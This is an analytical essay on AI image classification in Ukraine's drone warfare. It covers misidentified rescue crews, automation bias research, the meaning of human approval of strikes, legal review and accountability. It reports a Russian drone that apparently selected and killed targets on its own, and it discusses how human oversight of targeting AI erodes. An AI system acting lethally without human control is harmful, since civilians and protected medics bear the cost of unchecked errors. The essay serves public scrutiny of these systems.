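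**Soldiers carrying a comrade.** A wounded soldier is protected from attack, but the soldiers carrying him may not be. According to the ICRC's online casebook, soldiers specially trained as auxiliary stretcher-bearers are protected while they do that work. An ordinary rifleman who picks up his friend does not have this protection. The law also forbids punishing anyone for giving medical care, trained or not, but that rule does not make it unlawful for the enemy to attack a soldier who is helping.

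When two riflemen are carrying a wounded man on a stretcher, a drone's explosive charge cannot single out the riflemen. An attacker might argue that they are lawful targets and that any injury to the wounded man is incidental. But if the attacker can see him, the duty to take feasible precautions is a strong reason to wait until the riflemen have put him down and moved away. The label "infantry, three people" would be correct for this group but would leave out the most important fact, that one of them is wounded and being carried by the others.

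A crew that has removed its red cross keeps its full legal protection. According to the Chatham House paper, the emblem helps others recognise medics, but the protection comes from the law, and nobody has to display the emblem. The paper gives an earlier example from Afghanistan, where Danish forces recommended that medics stop showing the emblem after the Taliban had attacked medical vehicles and personnel.

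A medical crew that hides the red cross emblem gives up its best means of being recognised. An attacker who kills medics without any reasonable way to tell who they were has generally not committed a war crime. False use of the emblem makes the problem worse. The Ukrainian Red Cross's *Strengthening the Protection of the Red Cross Emblem* reports that misuse has grown during the war, and that the Health Ministry changed the rules for identifying and marking medical units and vehicles in November 2024. Better control of the emblem helps crews that display it, but does not help software recognise crews that hide it.

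*Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that Ukraine increasingly uses unmanned ground vehicles to evacuate the wounded, and that Russian forces attack them with FPV drones and artillery. A robot can qualify as a medical transport because the definition does not require a driver. The difficulty is again exclusive use, since the same model may deliver ammunition and collect casualties on the same day. According to Draft IDF's *War in Ukraine*, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the armed forces carried out more than 9,000 robot missions in March 2026, a figure that includes both supply runs and evacuations.

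If the army has not assigned the robot exclusively to medical work, the enemy may treat it as military equipment. The person lying on it is still protected, and an attacker who can see that person could usually wait and strike the robot after it has unloaded. An empty robot on its way to a casualty is harder to recognise, because it may be fully protected as a medical transport yet look exactly like one going to collect mortar shells.

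In October 2026 the Ukrainian armed forces reported their first evacuation of a wounded soldier by a heavy multicopter drone, according to hartpunkt's *Air CASEVAC* (2026). Additional Protocol I has separate rules for medical aircraft, and near the front line their protection can be fully effective only if both sides have agreed on the flight in advance. Without an agreement the aircraft flies at its own risk, although the enemy must spare it after recognising it as medical. Heavy multicopters also drop bombs, so soldiers below have good reason to shoot before identifying the aircraft.

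### Ten thousand groups of people

Even a good classifier would have trouble with rescue crews. Suppose, for example, that it examines 9,800 combat groups and 200 rescue crews and labels 95% of each correctly, which is generous given how little the camera may show.

| | Labelled "combat" | Labelled "rescue" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat groups | 9,310 | 490 | 9,800 |
| Rescue crews | 10 | 190 | 200 |
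| All groups | 9,320 | 680 | 10,000 |
| Share of labels that are correct | 99.9% | 28% | 95% |

The software labels ten rescue crews as combat groups. It also produces 680 "rescue" labels, of which 490 (72%) are wrong. These errors have the same cause as the false alarms on images without equipment. Combat groups are far more common than rescue crews, so even the small share that the software mislabels outnumbers the 190 crews it recognises.

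An operator who checks ten "rescue" labels will find that about seven of them mark combat groups. Some of those groups may escape during the check, and the operator's unit earns no points for them. If the operator dismisses a correct label and a drone kills the rescue crew, the video may show only people in camouflage, so nobody learns of the mistake. So the label seems to the operator to be nearly always a nuisance. Russian soldiers could make this worse by carrying an empty stretcher to avoid attack.

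Ignoring the label would still be a serious error. A group has a 2% chance of being a rescue crew before the software examines it, and a 28% chance once the software labels it "rescue". If operators ignored all 680 "rescue" labels, they would miss the warning for 190 crews. If each check took two more minutes of observation, checking every "rescue" label would take about 23 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000 groups.

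Developers could make the "rescue" label more credible by raising its threshold. Suppose a stricter setting recognised only 160 of the 200 crews but wrongly labelled just 98 combat groups as "rescue". The label would then be right 62% of the time, but 40 crews instead of ten would get the label "combat". If operators checked every "rescue" label and always recognised a real crew, the original setting would spare 190 crews and the stricter one 160. The stricter setting would spare more crews if its greater credibility led operators to check every label, while at the original setting they checked fewer than 84%. The best threshold therefore depends on how often operators check the label at each setting, which developers cannot learn from test pictures.

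The reliability of the "rescue" label also depends on the mix of groups in the area. On a road behind the front where one group in five is a rescue crew, the original software's label would be right about 83% of the time. Operators there would have good reason to trust it, although operators at the front line had learned to ignore it.

### Could better labels save lives?

A strike can follow a detection within minutes, and an operator watching many feeds may not notice a stretcher at the edge of one picture. Better classification software could mark the stretcher and give the operator a reason to look again. In the example, it would do this for 190 of the 200 crews that operators would otherwise have to notice unaided.

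The main objection is that operators would have good reason to trust the "combat" label, which is right 99.9% of the time in the example, yet ten of the groups given that label would be rescue crews. These would probably be mostly crews in camouflage and armoured vehicles, whose pictures contain the least evidence of their role. The software could still give the label a high confidence score, and operators who tend to accept its output would have little reason to look again.

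Danylo Tsvok of the Defence Ministry's AI centre told UNITED24 Media that AI systems should be able to justify what they propose. This would help prevent misidentification if the justification listed what the software had found in the image. An operator can check a description such as "six people, one tracked vehicle, moving west" and see that nothing in the picture establishes whether the people are soldiers, civilians or rescuers.

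A safer design would drop the "combat" label for groups of people and only flag visible signs that someone may have protection, such as a person lying down, a stretcher or a red cross. Operators could use such a flag as a reason to look again, but not as confirmation that a group is fit to attack. Some false certainty would remain, since operators might come to read the absence of a flag as clearance. The design would also do little on a drone that chooses its own course of action. According to Niemeyer (2026), in *Die Drohne entscheidet selbst, wen sie tötet*, a Russian drone of this kind killed three Ukrainians near Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. With no operator to take a second look, such a drone would have to break off its attack at every flag, including the false ones, and an army might well switch that function off.

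Medics could also identify themselves electronically. The treaty rules on the emblem already provide for light, radio and electronic signals, and with these the software would not have to infer a role from a picture. But crews that have painted over their red crosses for fear of attack are unlikely to switch on a transmitter that reveals their position.

The same fear is a reason to be cautious about any software that recognises medics. Andrii and Santa, on opposite sides, both said that the enemy seeks out medics because a unit without one loses more of its wounded. A "rescue crew" marker on a map that thousands of people can see would help anyone trying to find medics and attack them. The flag would be safer if only the crew about to strike saw it, while they could still hold back, and if DELTA did not keep it on the map.

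## How far operators rely on the software

In most of the Ukrainian system, an operator looks at the picture before anyone acts on the software's label, so a wrong label can be caught before it does harm. This check works only if operators judge the picture for themselves. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to overlook what the machine did not flag. This bias can lead to errors of commission, in which the operator acts on a wrong detection, for example by entering a truck on the map because the software marked a shed as one. It can also lead to errors of omission, such as missing a tank in plain view because the software put no frame round it.

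Operators can also rely on the software too little. After many false alarms, they may dismiss a correct alert after barely looking at it. Researchers call the rejection of sound machine advice "algorithm aversion." *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites earlier research in which people trusted a system less once it had failed, even if it was normally highly reliable.

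All of these faults become more likely when software searches the images before a person looks at them. An operator who sees a frame on the screen already knows where to look and what to expect, and only has to judge whether the shape could be a truck, which many shapes could. Nothing prompts the operator to check areas without a frame, and someone with thirty feeds open has little time to do so. But if four in ten alerts are wrong, an operator who has just dismissed several sheds will be quicker to dismiss the next frame, even if it contains a tank.

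Both over-reliance on automated systems and distrust of them have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn write that failures in the Patriot air defence system's automatic tracking and friend-or-foe identification helped cause two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. The crews' established practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

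### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used features such as the shape of the tail to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

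In most test rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Its advice was right or wrong at random.

People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. But switching is not always a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to follow an AI that has supposedly been tested extensively.

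Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the first survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
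| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switched when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was "still in testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The third row is the most useful because it leaves out the rounds in which the AI was right. Cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, compared with nearly one time in five for the public. The estimate adjusts for accuracy in practice, so the cadets' greater skill at recognizing aircraft doesn't explain the whole gap. Their training may explain the rest, but they also took part three years later than the public, when AI was much more familiar. The last two rows show that cadets paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested, while the public hardly did.

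The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and it concludes that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. That conclusion is doubtful. The cadets' figure appears to be 229 out of all 516 of their easier rounds with AI advice. If the AI was right in about half of those rounds, cadets would have rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten. It is much more likely that many of them had already given the right answer and kept it.

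The cadets also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a frame in VEZHA appears before the operator has formed a view. Operators might therefore follow wrong detections more often than the cadets did. The experiment did not test errors of omission.

### Why people miss rare targets

Research on visual search is a better guide to errors of omission. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search pictures for a target and varied how often one was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the same effect in searches of moving images, baggage X-rays and mammograms.

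Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. Some misses come from habit, because a person who has answered "nothing there" hundreds of times starts to give that answer too quickly. Training does not remove the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers.

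Good software makes this problem worse in the images it leaves unmarked. In the illustrative day of 50,000 images, one in 50 shows equipment. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the software leaves 48,810 images unmarked, of which 300, or about one in 163, show equipment. An operator who looks through these will find equipment less often than in the full set and will probably search less carefully. More than half of the marked images show equipment, so rarity is not a problem there.

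Rarity matters most for rescue crews, which account for only ten of the 9,320 "combat" labels, or about one in 930, in the example with 10,000 groups of people. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searching for illegal items found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, about as rarely as the mislabelled crews. At that rate, operators would notice fewer than three of the ten crews labelled "combat". A game is weak evidence for the exact number, and a stretcher may be easier or harder to spot than a hidden weapon. Still, the result is a good reason not to count on operators to catch the software's rarest and worst mistakes.

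### From the laboratory to trained soldiers

In one experiment, people classified images by whether they contained more dark or light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice whenever 60% of the cells were dark and 40% were light. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people without AI advice got 4% of these images wrong, while people with it got 35% wrong, even though the task was easy and the evidence was in front of them. The results varied widely between participants, so some probably followed the advice almost every time while others largely ignored it. An average for all Ukrainian operators could hide similar differences.

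How much operators rely on the software also depends on the effort needed to correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An operator is in a similar position if accepting a label takes one click but changing it requires opening a menu.

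Many studies of automation bias probably exaggerate how common it is among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and had good reason to finish quickly. Three tested experts on tasks like their real work and found much weaker evidence. All four studies that found no evidence of bias also tested experts on suitable tasks.

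Expertise offers only partial protection, however. Fingerprint examiners often start from a list of possible matches that software has ranked by similarity. According to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, when researchers secretly shuffled such lists, examiners still spent more time on whichever print was at the top.

Ukrainian operators probably accept fewer wrong detections than online workers would, because they know what a tank looks like and their comrades may die if they make a mistake. There is less reason to think they are immune to the effect of rare targets, which affects professionals too. None of the experiments reproduces a night shift in a command post under attack, so their percentages are not estimates for Ukraine.

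### What people in Ukraine say

No published study appears to have measured how often Ukrainian operators accept wrong detections, miss unmarked objects or override the software. *Adoption Barriers of Unmanned Aerial Systems in the Armed Forces* (Navickienė, 2026), a study of the Lithuanian forces, reports that there is little research anywhere on soldiers' trust in drones. In June 2026 Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's AI centre, told LB.ua that his team was still working out with military units how to measure AI's contribution. He wants to know whether AI speeds up the process from detection to strike and makes strikes more accurate. Those measures would not show how often operators disagree with the software or which is right when they do.

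The available accounts suggest that trust in the software varies a good deal. LB.ua's interviewers say drone manufacturers often complain that some units prefer to do the work themselves with familiar methods. Tsvok thinks this scepticism fades once soldiers see results, and says the units he works with are eager for the technology. Those units chose to work with an AI centre, so they may not be typical. The experienced drone pilots who prefer to fly the final approach by hand distrust guidance software rather than image classification, but their distrust has a sound basis because they can compare the software's results with their own.

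In October 2026 Radio Svoboda, RFE/RL's Ukrainian service, opened a report on AI at the front with an enthusiastic quotation. It says that "you may not even see this target", but the AI detects it from a kilometre away and marks it with a square. This is a real advantage, but such detections are also the hardest to check, because an operator who cannot see the target can only trust the square or wait until the drone gets closer. Experts told RBC-Ukraine that smoke, dust and unusual angles can make even a well-trained model misclassify a target. These conditions also make the image harder for a person to judge.

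Operators' response to a detection also depends on how the screen displays it. OSINTukraine (2025) summarises a report by the German newspaper Bild on strike videos from the Azov corps, in which green boxes marked possible targets and purple boxes marked targets the software had already recognised. A box turned red once the operator approved an attack. New York Times reporters saw a different colour scheme in another unit's command post, where green marked Russian equipment and a red frame marked a Russian soldier. Someone used to the Azov display could easily think a red frame there meant that a colleague had already approved an attack.

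The software for the Hornet, an attack drone made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, leaves the operator even less to do. According to The Insider's *General AI*, the software looks for details such as vehicle tracks, the black number plates of the Russian military and painted V or Z markings. It then ranks the targets and offers options, and the operator only has to confirm one. Operators can confirm a suggestion without really looking at the picture, which they could not do if they had to find and mark the target themselves.

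### Speed, fatigue, volume and rewards

"We need to be faster than the enemy in decision-making," Tsvok told the Associated Press, as quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026). The Ukrainian outlet Frontliner claims in *AI soldier* that AI has cut the time for tactical decisions from hours to minutes. If most of the saving comes from finding the target and passing on its position, the operator may have as much time as before to check the image. The danger is that commanders come to expect the check to be just as fast. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* raises this concern about American strikes on Iran, questioning whether people can deliberate faster just because the rest of the process has sped up.

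Research does not clearly show that time pressure increases automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice on medical images, describes earlier findings as mixed and suggests that the effect depends on the task. A hurried operator might accept every mark the software makes on an image, but might equally ignore the marks and rely on a first impression.

The evidence on volume is stronger. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that researchers mainly link automation bias to multitasking, although it can also occur in a single task if the output is hard to verify. An operator with thirty feeds faces both problems. The ministry claims that AI saves analysts up to 90% of their time. If analysts spend 48 minutes on footage that used to take eight hours, they no longer look at most of it, and whether that matters depends on what the software missed.

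Fatigue makes operators more dependent on the software and less able to check it. In *Ukraine's soldiers in 2026*, Frontliner writes that four years of war without a clear end wear down even the most resilient people, and calls for proper rotation and time to recover. Because checking takes effort, tired operators could well miss more vehicles the software hasn't marked and accept more wrong frames. No public data show how the rate of either error changes over a shift in Ukraine.

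Units earn points for confirmed hits but not for deciding against a strike. Hitting a shed earns nothing either, so a crew with only a few drones left has good reason to check that a supposed truck is not a shed. The incentive to check is probably weakest where a mistaken strike would still count as a hit if nobody noticed the error, such as a strike on medics in camouflage.

Better software can also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose 10% of the software's labels are wrong and operators catch nine in ten of these mistakes. The mistakes that reach the map then make up 1% of all labels. If the developers cut the error rate to 2%, but operators come to trust the software and catch only half of the mistakes, 1% of all labels are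 still mistakes that reach the map.

### The comparison with Lavender

The best-known allegation of hasty checks on a military AI's output concerns Israel. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Six intelligence officers told the reporters that it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

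The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to verify each target independently. Citing later Washington Post reporting, Kahn and colleagues think the early claim that operators had only seconds to decide is probably wrong. In their account, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders would accept.

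That account changes what has to be fixed. If operators rush the checks their orders require, training and better screens may help. If commanders have accepted a certain error rate, even a careful operator who follows the rules will approve some wrong targets. The question of what error rate to accept also arises in Ukraine whenever someone sets the threshold for an alert or decides how much checking a strike requires.

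Lavender reportedly rated people using data about their communications and contacts, so no photograph could confirm that a rating was right. An operator checking an Avengers result in VEZHA can see the object itself, and twenty seconds may be more than enough to confirm a tank in a clear picture. Checking a group of people in camouflage is closer to the Lavender case, because the operator has to establish who they are, and the picture may not show that however long the operator looks.

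### Ways to reduce over-reliance

Showing operators how uncertain the software is could help, if they pay attention to it. The West Point cadets responded to information about how well tested their adviser was. A screen could show operators, for example, that detections of snow-covered vehicles have recently been right only half the time, which is more useful than a raw confidence score that may be too high. The orange frames for objects that could be friend or foe are a simple version of this idea, but they fail when the software is confident and wrong.

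General warnings help much less. In the experiment with cell images, people warned about AI errors got 32% of the critical images wrong, while people who weren't warned got 35% wrong. The warning had a clearer effect in a second phase, which tested whether people had taken on the AI's bias. Error rates were 15% with a warning, 24% without one and 6% for people who had never had AI advice. Telling operators that software makes mistakes may therefore help them keep their own judgement in the long run, but it doesn't tell them which frames the software has misclassified.

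Supervisors could also plant test images among the real ones and tell operators afterwards what they had missed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that such images, with feedback, reduced misses of rare targets. The benefit was greatest for the kind of target that appeared most often in the test images, so planted tanks would probably do little to help operators notice stretchers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways that Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce misses. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also produced more false alarms.

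Planted images could also be used to measure how often operators accept a wrong label, and this second use may be more useful to the army. Supervisors could show operators 200 wrongly labelled images and count how many they accept, which would give an error rate that nobody has published. They would have to use recorded footage or keep the entries off the DELTA map, because a strike crew might otherwise set out to attack a tank that isn't there.

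How much a second reviewer helps depends on how the two people work. Having two people search together was one of the six methods that failed in Wolfe's experiments. Independent checks are more promising, though they help only if the two people miss different targets. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, having two people screen the same mammograms did at least as well as planting test images. In DELTA, the strike crew and the analysts who look at an entry already know what the first operator called it. A second opinion would be more independent if the reviewer saw the picture without the label. The army could reserve this for groups of people and doubtful vehicles, where a mistake would do the most harm.

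Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations of AI output that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. The designs that worked best made users verify the output themselves. A label such as "Truck, 95%" doesn't show a Hornet operator which details to check. A more useful explanation would mark where the software detected a number plate or painted Z, so the operator could check whether it is really there.

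*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists, among the proposed remedies for bias, interfaces that make users stop and think before they decide. VEZHA could ask operators to enter their own label before it shows the software's, as the cadets had to do. This would add a few seconds per object, which hardly matters for a stationary howitzer under a net but could let a moving vehicle escape. It also wouldn't help operators find objects that the software hadn't marked. Someone would have to search the footage without the software's frames, and the army would have to give that person time to do so.

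## What human approval of a strike requires

After an operator has judged what a drone image shows, someone still has to decide whether to attack. In late August 2026, Ukraine's Defence Ministry restated its position that software can point out a possible target and shorten the time needed to assess it, but the decision to attack "remains with a human", according to *AI saves Defense Forces analysts up to 90% of their time*. The ministry calls this principle "human in the loop" and says that Ukraine follows it systematically.

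The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's text on smart weapons gives the operator a larger role than the August wording does. It has a person make the final decision on both selecting the target and engaging it. Under the August wording, software might pick one vehicle out of a column and leave the operator only to approve or reject the strike.

It is unclear how firm the rule is. According to an August 2026 UNITED24 Media article, *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, the ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets "in the final stages of interception". The article also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the rules are internal orders for particular kinds of drone. But CSIS found no Ukrainian law or policy that defines an autonomous weapon, and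 without a definition a commander can't easily tell which drones a ban covers.

CSIS also says that Ukrainian practice lets operators override autonomous functions. Overriding an attack is a weaker form of control than approving it, because an attack that doesn't need approval goes ahead if the operator is distracted.

### Pressing, confirming and judging

Suppose the software marks a truck beside a farmhouse, and a strike crew has a drone within range. At a minimum, "a human decides" means that someone presses a button to launch the attack. This prevents a false alarm from starting an attack while nobody is at the screen, but the person pressing the button may know nothing about the truck.

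A person can confirm the label by looking at the image and agreeing that the object is a truck. This catches sheds and hay bales that the software has mislabeled as trucks, but it doesn't establish whose truck it is, who is in a nearby farmhouse or whether the explosive charge would bring down the farmhouse wall.

A person who judges the attack independently has to answer those questions too, and consider whether anything would be lost by waiting until the truck drives off.

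| What the person does | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses a button | About a second | A prompt on the screen | To launch |
| Confirms the label | Seconds for a tank in clear view, minutes for a group of people | A picture with enough detail | To correct or reject the label |
| Judges the target and the likely harm | Seconds in an empty field, possibly hours beside a house | The picture, its age, positions of friendly troops, signs of civilians, the weapon's effects | To refuse, wait, choose another weapon or call off the attack |

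How long approval takes depends mostly on the scene. If a Russian tank is firing from an open field, an experienced commander can make all three decisions almost at once.

In the Ukrainian workflow, different people often make the judgments that lead to a strike. An operator confirms the label and puts the object on the DELTA map, the commander responsible for the area decides whether to attack, and a pilot flies the drone. Each step is a chance to catch a mistake, but mistakes can get through if the commander assumes that the operator has checked for civilians while the operator assumes that this is the commander's job. A commander who looks only at the marker on the map decides with less information than the operator had.

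The ministry has not said which of the three it means. Its statement would be true whether a commander studies the video for ten minutes or a tired soldier clicks "confirm".

### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I binds both Ukraine and Russia, and it requires more than clicking to approve a strike. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection, such as the protection given to medics and the wounded. They must choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful.

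The article does not forbid a commander to rely on software, but it does not treat the software's label as verification. How much checking it requires depends on what is "feasible", which states generally take to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. A crew whose reconnaissance drone is already circling over a quiet road can easily watch for another minute, while a crew watching a howitzer that is shelling a village has a good reason to act sooner.

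The illustrative day of 50,000 images shows why looking at the picture before approving a strike is close to the legal minimum. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 41% of the software's alerts were wrong. Checking an alert takes about ten seconds, and it would be very hard to argue that this was not feasible when the target is a parked truck.

Better technology can also make the duty to verify more demanding. A commander who can open the original image in DELTA has more feasible ways to check the target than a gunner with only a radio message, and so has less excuse for not using them.

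The duty to cancel an attack lasts until impact, which makes it hard to fulfil when a drone finishes the flight on its own. CSIS reports that the range at which drones can lock onto a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers those distances in 11, 36 and 72 seconds. If jamming cuts the link at lock-on, nobody can stop the attack during that time, even if a civilian appears near the target.

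Artillery has the same problem, since a shell can be in the air for a minute and no one can recall it. The law has never required that every weapon be recallable. But a drone crew that knows it may lose the link has to judge, before lock-on, who might arrive at the target in the next half minute.

### Does the software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of the same Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An attack drone clearly needs such a review, but whether Avengers needs one is disputed.

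The argument against requiring legal review of classification software is that the software itself injures nobody. It resembles binoculars or a map, and armies don't normally review binoculars for legality. If the duty covered every tool that informs an attack, it would extend to weather forecasts and radios, and lawyers would have less time to review weapons.

The case for a review rests on the words "means or method", which must cover more than weapons. Unlike binoculars, the software marks some vehicles and leaves out others. If it largely determines which objects a commander considers, it affects how the army chooses its targets, which is part of how the army fights. A wrong label can also directly cause an unlawful strike, the kind of result the review exists to prevent.

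The second argument is stronger for software whose output leads quickly to strikes than for a program that sorts an archive. The dispute matters little once the same model runs on a drone that detects targets itself, because the classifier is then part of a weapon. The ministry says that models trained on Avengers' data support such drones. It would make little sense to wait until then to examine the classifier.

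Because the software is retrained, a lawyer who approves it in January may be looking at a different model in July. The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, made up of experts from states party to a UN weapons convention, drafted a workable test for when a new review is needed. Its *Rolling text* (2025) called for a review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. By that test, retraining on new pictures of snow-covered tanks would rarely call for a new review, but adding infantry to a detector that used to find only vehicles would.

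States disagree about how far the duty to review binds them. Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, told the group in September 2026 that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Ukraine has joined the protocol, so its obligations include the duty to review, but it is not publicly known whether it has reviewed Avengers.

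### Who could answer for a wrongful strike

If the software labeled a medical team "combat", an operator accepted the label, a commander ordered the attack and a drone killed the medics, it would be difficult to hold either the operator or the commander criminally responsible.

An operator who approved a strike without noticing a stretcher would probably have made an honest mistake, which is generally not a war crime. War crimes law punishes people mainly for what they intended or knew. In the Galić case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, so an operator who saw the stretcher and approved the strike anyway would be at serious risk of conviction.

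A commander is responsible for unlawful orders he gives, and for crimes by subordinates that he knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. The case against him is stronger if he created the conditions for the mistake, for instance by demanding approvals within five seconds despite reports that the software confused medics with infantry. But a commander who followed an army-approved procedure could argue that the army was responsible.

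Developers are even further from criminal liability. A prosecutor would normally have to show that they knowingly helped to commit a crime, and selling a detector that misses many ambulances is not enough to show this. A developer who hid test results from the army would be easier to hold liable, perhaps under contract law. The distinction between developer and user partly disappears for Avengers, since the defence ministry owns the platform.

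The state can still be responsible even if no individual is found guilty. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to the conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. A dead medic's relative might get money and an apology that way, though nobody would go to prison.

Critics fear that everyone in such a chain will have a plausible excuse. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. This argument is persuasive for criminal guilt, since a court can hardly convict someone for a decision he had no real chance to make, but it is less persuasive for the state's responsibility, because the state chose to use the system.

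DELTA's records already link each object to an image and to the person who reported it, but investigators of a strike would also need to know which label the software showed, which version was running, how long the operator looked at the image and whether the commander opened it. If the army recorded these four details for every strike, it could better determine whether an operator was careless or was careful but had a poor image.

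Under the expert group's draft at the UN talks, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and states must have effective mechanisms for investigating incidents. In September the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, softened two of the later paragraphs, apparently those on suppressing and investigating violations. He wanted to avoid "interfering in internal matters", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

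### Speed and survival

Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian ministry's AI centre, told the Associated Press that AI is "not only a competitive advantage. It's about our survival", as quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Ukraine Bets on AI* (2026). Russia has more soldiers and equipment, and a Ukrainian battery that fires second may be destroyed before it can fire. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, so crews needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. More Ukrainians would die under any rule that removed this help.

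The argument that human approval takes too long is strongest for weapons that work in seconds, especially interceptors that shoot down Shahed drones. A mistake there also does less harm on the whole, because a Shahed carries no people and Ukraine has closed its sky to civilian flights. The argument is much weaker for reconnaissance images. In the Khartiia Corps, artillery now opens fire three to five minutes after a unit reports a position. Checking the image for 20 seconds would lengthen that time by 7 to 11%. The delay will sometimes let a launcher escape, but those cases can't justify routinely skipping the check.

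Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, thinks human approval is an illusory check. He told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to a fast and authoritative machine. He said everyone is happy when operators agree with the machine and are right, but that it changes nothing when they disagree and turn out to be right.

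Hoskins is right about the pressure, and the points system adds to it. But human approval still matters, because when an operator rejects a wrong label, the people in the picture stay alive. The evidence on automation bias doesn't justify calling the check nonsense either. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about one time in twelve, which is a reason to improve the check.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC warns that existing limits may erode as armies use autonomous weapons in more places and against more kinds of targets, develop swarms and bring AI into targeting. This can happen even if the rules still require human approval, because the time available for it can shrink.

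Explainable AI is one proposed remedy, and Tsvok wants systems that can justify what they propose. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports requiring the operation of autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. After some governments objected that these are not agreed terms in the law of war, in den Bosch adjusted the draft to require that people be able to understand the system, because it is difficult to ensure that they actually do.

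An explanation of why a program like Avengers labelled an object as it did would help the operator confirm the label. It would help little in deciding whether to strike a farmhouse, because the software does not assess who is inside.

In her UNITED24 Media article, Lucile Brizard asks whether Ukraine should have to justify using such tools at all. A country fighting for its existence against an invader that regularly breaks the rules can reasonably resent lectures from countries at peace. Hoskins, despite his doubts about human control, told her that a state facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible".

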